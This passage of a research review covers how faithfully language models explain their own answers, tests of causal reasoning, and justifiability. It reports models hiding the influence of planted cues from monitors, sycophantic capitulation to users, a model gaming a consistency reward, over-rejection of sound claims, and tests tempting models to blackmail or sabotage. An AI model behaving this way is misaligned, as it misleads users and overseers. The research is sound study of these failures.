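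G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

A recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 give a G-mean of 0.85. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the cues held out for testing changed only about 16% of one model's answers. A monitor that never reported any influence would be right about 84% of the time for that model, but its recall, and therefore its G-mean, would be zero.

CST raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. In a typical case, a woman ate the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it, and the user suggested that this was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's view. After training, it wrote that it would normally call the act unacceptable,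 but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

Describing the whole test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt, without training it, raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same simulator, but without rewriting, took over ten hours to reach a level that CST reached in two. The resulting G-mean on new cues was about 67%, against 81% for CST, and the reasoning became about a third longer.

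Verbalization fine-tuning, which Miles Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also rewrites reasoning in which a monitor missed a cue's influence, then trains the model to imitate the rewritten version. Unlike verbalization fine-tuning, CST checks the text against the answer the model actually gives without the cue, and it also trains against bad examples. In a comparison by Hase and Potts, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5, although the comparison used the test that CST trains for.

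### Where the training stops working

CST improved the simulator's accuracy on general counterfactuals by only about 2 points, and part of that gain did not come from the explanations. On two of four datasets, the simulator improved just as much without seeing the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the benefit of seeing the reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. There was no improvement on general-knowledge questions.

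A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It guessed which cue to discuss and was often wrong. An answer depends on too many features of the input for a short explanation to cover. Miller's point that a "why" question needs a contrast also applies here, because a general counterfactual could change almost anything, whereas a planted cue makes the contrast obvious.

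More surprisingly, training largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect. Training on four such cues raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean only from 53% to 57%, while training on cues that argue for an answer raised it from 34% to 72%. The model fitted the training examples perfectly but did not generalise. Hase and Potts suspect that this reflects language models' known trouble with negation.

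CST for planted cues carried over to other subjects. After training on general-knowledge questions, a smaller model improved by 28 to 47 points on questions about science, ethics and medicine. But Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and general counterfactuals, so the method does not pass the demanding test proposed in 2024.

### Rewarding a mention only when the influence was real

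In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether it changes the model's decision. The model then explains its decision. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the decision or leaves out an insertion that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

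Suppose a model is given a question in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. Its explanation should mention secrecy if adding the word "secretly" changes the answer, for example to Jordan wanting to take credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

The measure of success is the correlation between influence and mention. For example, suppose 100 questions each contain an insertion, and half of the insertions are influential. If the model mentions 40 of the 50 influential insertions and 10 of the 50 others, its average reward is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.6. Mentioning every insertion would give an average reward of 0.5 and a correlation score of zero, so a model cannot do well that way.

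The researchers compared two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Yet when these models explained a decision in their own words, they rarely mentioned the influences they could now detect. The second used the new reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and taught the models to include influential words in their explanations. The correlation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

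For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief about the answer, the paper reports correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same figures for both kinds of training, which suggests a mistake in one of them. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama models trained on random words reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, but Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions did not transfer to random words.

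The main weakness is that the training is off-policy, meaning that it relies on data from an earlier version of the model. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and did not update the record. Inserting "secretly" might change the original model's decision but no longer affect the model halfway through training. The reward would still encourage an explanation that mentions the word, although that explanation would now be false. The final scores use the trained model's own decisions, but those may have shifted towards the old record, in which case part of the improvement would come from changed behaviour rather than better explanations. The researchers acknowledge this but did not measure the shift. Recomputing the influences at every step would fix the problem, but it would require many more runs.

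### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted cues are convenient because the researchers already know what to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that investigates unexpected behaviour in response to ordinary prompts. It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
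2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge rates how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

A complete investigation costs about one to two dollars. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that they ran from 2 to 9. The experiments traced the mistake to the parameter names.

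| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" renamed | about 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | about 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Rest of the script removed | about 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | about 73% |

Gemma apparently relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean together, even though it had correctly worked through the function's arithmetic. The table also rules out some rival explanations, such as confusion caused by the rest of the script. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, and they think many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

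They turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To reduce the effect of random variation, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and false only if it was at most 15. They then asked whether tools for reading a network's activations help an AI system judge such claims. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into labelled features.

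The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
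| Plus a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. This result is more convincing because members of the team had helped develop two of the tools. The tools' outputs often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's outputs included that link for only 3 of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

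This does not count against every kind of interpretability research. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. They therefore did not test interchange interventions, which causal abstraction relies on. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped uncover hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Such training tends to produce activations that are easy to notice because they are unrelated to the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

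### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 37,000 to 40,000 such claims per model. Each model saw one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and learned to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on simulated safety tests rather than real conversations. They came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score on the same claims.

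The training also helped with planted hints, though it had not included any. In conversations where the user had stated an opinion about a moral dilemma, the untrained 8B model always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the answer and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model never reported an influence before training and detected 11% of them afterwards, with no false alarms. The training generalised more widely than Hase and Potts found, probably because the examples were far more varied.

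Predicting the effect of an edit that somebody else proposes is easier than explaining a behaviour from scratch. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations, the results were mixed. With planted hints, the larger model correctly judged whether to blame the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones. The explanations had become confident and specific but were often wrong. A strong observer could already predict well from the conversation, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make its predictions worse.

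The study also tested a way to stop training from changing the behaviour that the model is learning to explain, the problem Cheah and colleagues left open. It added a penalty when the model's responses to ordinary prompts drifted from those of the original. The penalty kept the behaviour almost unchanged but did not make the predictions more accurate. It does remove one doubt about what the model has learned, and developers could use this method after all other training.

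### Whether a correct prediction reveals the true cause

Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is some evidence that an explanation is causal, since a correlation would often fail this test. The strength of the evidence depends on which interventions the testers try. In the loan example, people either earn 40 and have savings of 20 or 30, or earn 60 and have savings of 30 or 40. The lender refuses everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. The explanation "we approve people who earn 60" therefore predicts every decision in the records, although the real rule also counts savings. Someone with an income of 40 and savings of 40 would reveal the mistake, but the records include no such person.

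Real records and artificial edits therefore both have drawbacks as tests. Real records, which the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues used, avoid absurd cases but may not separate causes that usually occur together. Artificial edits can separate these causes, but they may produce inputs on which the model behaves oddly, and someone has to think of the right edit. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list for a story, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when it was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. A test that changed only the other shows on the list might never have revealed the effect of position.

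As with the network that adds three numbers, some differences show up only when researchers intervene inside the model. A false account of the order of a model's steps could still predict every output.

An explanation may also help an observer without using information specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families they tested, the replacement explanations preserved about nine tenths of the gain. Most of an explanation's predictive value therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer. These may often be the true reasons, since different models learn from similar data, but a model can give them without access to its own workings.

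The remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points was consistent across families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such knowledge in their setting. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. Both models apparently learned what kind of edit tends to matter, much as an outside observer would.

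A lender may not care where the knowledge comes from as long as the explanations are reliable. But in most of these experiments, someone could have made the change and rerun the model, which is more reliable than asking it. Self-explanations would be most valuable where this check isn't possible, for example when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test but never wrote that down. Karvonen and colleagues accept that success on checkable cases is only indirect evidence about cases that can't be checked.

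## Whether reasoning models can reason about causes in the world

Rerunning a model shows what it would have answered, but not what would have happened to anyone's savings. A model's answer that a pay rise of 6.7 is enough for the loan applicant is a claim about the world. Judea Pearl argues that a system that learned only from observations could not work out whether such a claim is true.

### Pearl's argument about learning from observations

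In *Turing Award Winner*, a 2026 interview by The Peterman Post, Pearl says that answering a question at one level of the ladder of causation requires assumptions from that level or a higher one. His example is a barometer, whose reading changes with the air pressure. The equation relating the two can be read in either direction, so records of both fit "pressure moves the needle" and "the needle moves the pressure" equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions of what happens if someone pushes the needle. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that more such records would not help determine which model is right.

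Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that half the patients in a trial survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. Both models predict the same trial results. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway under the first model, and would have lived without the drug under the second.

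In 2018, Pearl concluded that machine learning had not yet got past the level of observing. Some researchers still apply this conclusion to language models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes virtually all language models as provably restricted to that level, because they learn from observational data.

Pearl has changed his mind about this. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had to reconsider his proof because text can contain causal information. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. With some prompting, it correctly explained that the prisoner would still have died if one soldier had not fired.

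In the 2026 interview, Pearl says that language models do not break his rule, because they learn from text in which doctors, scientists and others have already interpreted the data, rather than from raw data. For example, the sentence "in a randomised trial, the drug halved deaths" describes the result of an intervention, even though the model only observes the sentence. The mathematics behind the claim that language models are provably stuck at the lowest level is correct, but it assumes data that carry no causal knowledge, so it does not apply to models trained on such text.

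### Causal parrots

A model could repeat the causal knowledge in its training text without being able to reason with it. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" and suggested that their correct answers to causal questions repeat causal facts from their training text. Pearl similarly told Mackenzie that year that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He predicted that it would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad example.

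Mackenzie also asked whether reinforcement learning could take a machine to the level of intervening, since the machine learns from the results of its own actions. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program learns which of the moves it has tried work best, but without a causal model it cannot infer anything about a move it has never tried. RLVR provides even less direct evidence about the world, because the model acts only by writing text. The reward shows which text leads to correct answers, not what a drug does to patients.

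If the parrot objection is right, models should fail on causal systems that no text has ever described.

### Calculating with an invented causal model

Lu and colleagues tested this with randomly generated structural causal models (SCMs), each with ten yes-or-no variables. Each question describes the whole SCM, including its probabilities, and asks for the distribution of one variable at one of three levels: observation, intervention or counterfactual. The researchers wrote 8,000 training and 8,000 test questions for each level, with no SCM in both sets. An answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.01 of the true distribution.

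Since the question supplies all the causal assumptions, the test measures only whether a model can calculate with them. This makes interventions easier than observations. In the bridge example, 25% of cables are corroded, and 20% of those fail but only 1% of sound ones. If a cable has failed, the probability that it was corroded is

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87.

If someone makes a cable fail by cutting it, the probability that it was corroded is still 0.25, because cutting a cable does not corrode it. The question requires no calculation, but a model that confuses intervening with observing would answer 0.87.

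Lu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions at three causal levels: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewarded a correct answer at the end of written reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct distribution immediately. For the two larger models, RLVR worked better on observations and interventions, especially when many variables affected the answer. It also worked better when these models were trained on one level and tested on another. Fine-tuning worked better for the smallest model at every level, and for all three sizes on counterfactuals.

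RLVR's success depended on what the model could already do. The smallest model initially tried to calculate its answers but rarely succeeded, so the reward had few successes to reinforce and the model learned to state an answer without calculating. The larger models learned a more efficient way to calculate. In a chain of ten binary variables, where each one affects the next, finding the probability of the last by brute force means adding up 512 products of ten numbers each, while working along the chain one variable at a time takes nine short sums. RLVR moved the larger models towards this second method and reduced errors such as treating an intervention as an observation.

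Much of the advantage came from written reasoning itself. On questions about observations and interventions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned in writing without extra training than when it answered directly after fine-tuning.

The failure on counterfactuals was more fundamental. A standard method uses two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for the imagined case, with the same background variables in both. In the responses the researchers read, no model tried this or worked out the background variables in any other way, even after RLVR. Explaining the method in the prompt made little difference. Lu and colleagues note that other studies found better results on everyday counterfactuals, and that their strict marking may explain part of the gap. The models were also fairly small and from 2024, so the failure is weak evidence about the best reasoning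 models of late 2026.

The successes count against the parrot objection, because a model cannot recite facts about an SCM that researchers have just invented. They do not address Pearl's current challenge, because Lu and colleagues' questions already contain the causal model. Pearl's challenge requires a system to discover the causes from raw patient records and some experiments it can run, with no access to what people have written. Pearl thinks language models would fail.

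### Undoing a change to get the original answer back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that needs no answer key, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. Microsoft's Phi-4 passed on this problem:

1. A shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. The number of OLED sets is 40 − 10 − 5 = 25.
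2. Suppose a promotion had sold 5 more smart TVs, with total sales still at 40. The answer becomes 40 − 15 − 5 = 20.
3. Suppose the shop cancels the promotion. The answer is 25 again, which matches the first.

Phi-4 failed on a problem about a child's toys. There were 62 toys, of which 48 were not balls, so 14 were balls. Phi-4 changed the total to 70 and got 22. It then restored the total to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and got 16. All three calculations were correct, but Phi-4 had not returned to the original problem.

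Word problems are linked to causality because some of their quantities determine others. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the source of the altered problems in this study, treats the calculation as a causal graph and each problem as one setting of its values. Changing a value and recalculating is then a counterfactual.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On school mathematics, most of them gave correct answers more often than consistent ones, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised solutions. On questions about short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than correct. On competition mathematics, they did badly on both measures. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for the school mathematics results, but the toy example suggests another. The model has to invent a change and word its exact reversal, a skill it doesn't need to solve the original problem.

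Passing is also weak evidence, because the third question is the same as the first. If Phi-4 had wrongly answered 19 in the second step about the televisions, it could still have answered 25 again to the third question and passed.

Lin and colleagues also used the test to improve answers. In one method, the model tried again until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. In the other, agreement was the reward for reinforcement learning. Computing this reward doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the researchers could train the models on the test questions themselves.

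On altered school problems, both methods generally improved accuracy, and the reward did slightly better than repeated attempts. Qwen models were an exception on one set, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning. Accuracy on the original school problems improved little or not at all. On altered programming questions, Llama models improved but the others got worse. One of the two sets of altered school problems only added irrelevant information, a change that has no counterpart among causal operations, according to *RE-IMAGINE*. Better results on that set may therefore come from ignoring distractions rather than from better reasoning about causes.

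A model can also exploit the reward by repeating its first answer. In one question, Randolph is 55 and five years older than Sydney. He reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the answer is 0. A Llama model deliberately trained for too long answered 55, then "cannot be determined", then 55. These answers pass the test, although the correct first answer is 0 and the model never undid its change. Lin and colleagues normally stop training early to prevent this. Asking the three questions separately, so that the model cannot see its first answer when it gives its third, would be safer but takes more computation.

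### Questions that the facts do not settle

Questions about real life, unlike word problems, often leave out information needed to answer them. Suppose the lender in the loan example refused an applicant with an income of 40, but the savings figure is missing from its records. Savings of 20 and 30 are both possible, so an income of 50 would have brought the total to either 75 or 85. The lender would refuse at 75 and approve at 85. The right response is that the known facts do not determine whether the higher income would have changed the decision, but that the missing savings figure would.

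*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 5,147 short scenarios from ten fields, and many of the scenarios require this kind of answer. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. The researchers want a "wise refusal", which identifies the flaw in the causal claim, names the missing information and declines to endorse the claim. Saying only that "more research is needed" does not count. In the golf scenario, the missing information is whether equally skilled players did better with that ball.

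A model can answer a counterfactual question with "valid", "invalid" or "conditional". One such question is whether Portland's basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The correct answer is "conditional", because Jordan would have had different teammates and coaches in Portland, and perhaps different injuries.

The newest models that Geng and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on subsets of the scenarios.

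| Measure | Cases | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound causal claims accepted | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| Unsound causal claims rejected | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on interventions at first | 304 | 87.8% | 96.7% |
| Correct on interventions after the user pushes back | 304 | 84.5% | 27.3% |
| Correct on counterfactuals | 200 | 59.5% | 56.0% |

Both models rejected every unsound claim, but Claude also rejected 40% of the sound ones, so some of its apparent care was a tendency to reject claims whether or not they were sound. When users disagreed with it, Claude abandoned about three quarters of its correct answers and all of its incorrect ones, so it was evidently responding more to the disagreement than to the evidence.

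On counterfactuals, GPT-5.2's most common mistake was to answer "conditional" when the facts settled the matter, which it did in 15% of cases. Older models more often invented a causal mechanism that the scenario did not mention, as GPT-3.5 did in 27.5% of cases.

Another test, on 1,000 scenarios, found that models often identify a flaw but still give an answer that does not reflect it. Five models, all older than GPT-5.2, did this in about half of all cases, although they identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases. In one scenario, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth drives both, but still concluded that the evidence weakly supported a benefit from chocolate.

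*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that models could withhold a causal judgement when given only a correlation, but did so less often in some settings where users wanted practical advice. In both studies, models did not always use the causal knowledge they had.

Some answers in Geng and colleagues' key are debatable. In one scenario, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and the question is whether the machine would have stayed silent if he had not. The keyed answer is yes, but GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" because the machine might have had a timer. In another, the keyed answer is to reject the claim that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, because the scenario makes no comparison with other policies. All six models accepted the claim, which is the standard explanation.

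An SCM would settle the question about the machine. A counterfactual has a definite answer if every setting of the background variables that fits the facts leads to the same result. But a short story does not list its background variables, so the people who write the answer key have to decide, for example, that a hidden timer is too far-fetched to consider but a different coach is worth considering. Of the 42 scenarios that at least four of six models answered incorrectly according to the key, 33 were about history, where such decisions are especially hard. Some of these answers may be reasonable disagreements with the key.

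### Results on more recent models

Studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models, with mixed results. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended "what if" questions. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where consequences usually follow more stable rules. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tested models that can interpret images. These models were fairly reliable at identifying causal relations in a picture, but less reliable at predicting what would happen if something in it changed.

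*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes scores on CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% with reasoning turned on and 49.3% without it. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier that cannot reason about counterfactuals, scored 79.1%. Superficial patterns in the questions must therefore predict many of the answers, so a high score would not demonstrate causal reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are also hard to interpret. When a model this capable does no better than guessing on short formal questions, ambiguous wording or a faulty answer key is at least as likely an explanation as an inability to reason.

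All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the scores do not show the limit of what late-2026 models can do. The evidence against the causal parrots objection is fairly good, since even small AI models can learn to calculate with invented causal models. But none of these tests measures whether the best models can discover causes from raw data, as Pearl demands.

### From causes in the world to causes of an answer

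Causal reasoning should help a model explain its own decisions. An explanation such as "savings of 40 would have changed the decision" requires the model to change one fact and work out the consequences, as a counterfactual about the world does. If the model fails to distinguish observing from intervening, its explanation might instead cite a feature that tends to accompany refusals but doesn't cause them.

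But a model also needs information about how it makes decisions, and Pearl's account of where language models get their causal knowledge suggests why they may lack it. Their training text contains many of people's theories about savings, drugs and human motives, but very little about how a particular network computes its answers. A model asked why it refused a loan can easily give the reasons a human lender would give. This would help explain why explanations swapped between model families kept most of their value for predicting behaviour.

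Finding out how a model would have behaved is also a different task from finding out how the world would have changed. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), the three levels of the ladder take the same form for a language model's outputs when we condition only on the prompt. The probability that the model would have refused under a different prompt is the probability that it refuses when given that prompt. We can therefore estimate it by running the model, without a theory of economics or medicine, but we can't estimate the effect of a pay rise on savings this way.

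A model can therefore have one of these abilities without the other. One model might give excellent advice about pay rises but never mention that an applicant's name affected its decision. Another might endorse the chocolate theory and give as its reason that the two figures rise together. Its reasoning about the world would be poor, but its explanation of the answer could still be faithful.

GPT-4o's actual response to the chocolate question contained better causal knowledge but explained its answer less well. It correctly named national wealth as the common cause, but then gave a conclusion that didn't follow from it. Someone who read only the remark about wealth would have expected GPT-4o to reject the claim.

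## Whether a causal explanation also justifies the output

GPT-4o's remark about national wealth was a good reason to reject the chocolate claim, but it did not lead GPT-4o to reject it. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might instead introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason would then be bad, although the tax could still be good policy.

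Some facts explain an action without being a reason of either kind. A prejudice that a recruiter is unaware of can explain why they turned down a candidate. Many philosophers call such a fact an explanatory reason.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that motivating reasons are causes. Someone may have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, yet act on only one: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. For Davidson, the reason they acted on is the one that caused the action. Many philosophers now reject his view that motivating reasons are mental states, and say that the reason is the fact that the noise will annoy the neighbour, not the person's belief that it will. Either way, finding out which reason the person acted on means asking a counterfactual question, such as whether they would still have vacuumed early if the neighbour had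 been away.

### The case for justifiability

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people should demand justifiable AI systems rather than explainable ones. They call a system justifiable if somebody can give an acceptable ethical justification of how its use distributes benefits and harms.

Babic and colleagues hold that an explanation should supply a motivating reason, and that the popular methods cannot do so. To explain why a system refused Steve a loan, LIME fits a simple linear formula that gives the same result for him. Stacey, another applicant, would get a different formula, because a straight line can match a curve only near one point. Babic and colleagues therefore call the formula a rationalisation. They make the same objection to SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

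Babic and colleagues also argue that people can do without motivating reasons. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol works, but patients trust it because they trust the trials and institutions behind approved drugs. An appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what motivated the judge, which even the judge may not know. A patient low in the queue for a kidney needs to hear how the queue weighs need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life. They want people to write such justifications, because data about what a majority prefers cannot settle what is right.

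### Justifications that depend on causes

The objection to LIME and SHAP is convincing, but it does not apply to every causal method. Interchange interventions change the network itself, and rerunning a model with a different name on a résumé tests the real system rather than a simplified copy. These methods may not find a motivating reason, since a network may not act on considerations as a person does. But an explanatory reason is often enough. A loan applicant wants to know whether their star sign affected the decision, not whether it functioned as a motivating reason. The more serious limitation is that the results are often incomplete, as they were in Im and colleagues' patching experiment.

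Several of Babic and colleagues' own examples also show that a justification can depend on causal facts. In one, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. If the white patients are sicker, the rule may still be acceptable. If doctors more often miss the illness in Black patients, the hospital is failing to apply its own rule. The refusal rates alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

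In another example, the first 50 places in a kidney queue all go to older white patients in poor health, and the next 50 to younger Black patients in good health. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify, but suggest that one could try if it came from a fair random draw. That defence depends on what produced the queue. A fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so a patient who saw this queue would have good reason to doubt that it came from one.

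They also imagine an organ-allocation program that is fair except that it treats people worse if they drive a red sports car. They use this example to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. The example also shows that good general principles do not justify a decision if the system departed from them, and people may discover the departure only by looking at how the system works. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception in a footnote, saying that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court.

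A causal explanation can undermine a justification, even though it cannot supply one. For example, "overqualified" might be an acceptable reason to reject a job candidate, but not if the model reaches that judgement more often for candidates with certain names.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

A machine-checked proof is the clearest case of a justification that does not depend on how anyone reached the answer. In a system such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The checker uses only the finished proof, so its result is the same whether a mathematician had a sudden insight or an AI model succeeded after a million failed attempts. The model's chain of thought could be nonsense and the theorem would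 still be proved.

The check covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement expresses what mathematicians meant. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so 1/0 = 0 is a theorem there.

Mathematicians and computer scientists also want to understand a result, not only know that it is correct. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video shows whether a person can explain why the theorem is true, and that explanation helps other researchers use its ideas. The video does not have to show how an AI system found the proof.

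### Training models to reason from principles

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not ask for good reasons, but some safety training does. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to apply written safety policies. Earlier methods used such policies only to label or rank answers, which left the model to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the text of the policies in four steps:

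1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant policy in the prompt, and the model writes reasoning and answers that refer to it. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and apply it.
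4. They use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning further, again with a reward model that can read the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, "so the cops can't find me". The o1 model decodes the message, reasons that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. Other developers have used different sources of rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes Context Reasoner, whose developers collected regulatory standards for a model to use in its reasoning.

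*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving reasons for the rules themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind its few firm rules, and otherwise to rely mostly on judgement. The company expects this approach to generalise better than unexplained rules. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help, even when that did not serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

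*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model originally misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this to 15%. When the examples more often included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the reasoning probably made the difference, although the instructions used to produce it may have changed the responses in other ways.

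Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, did as well with 3 million tokens as the tempting scenarios did with 85 million. The most important step in producing these examples was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

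### Whether the stated reason made the difference

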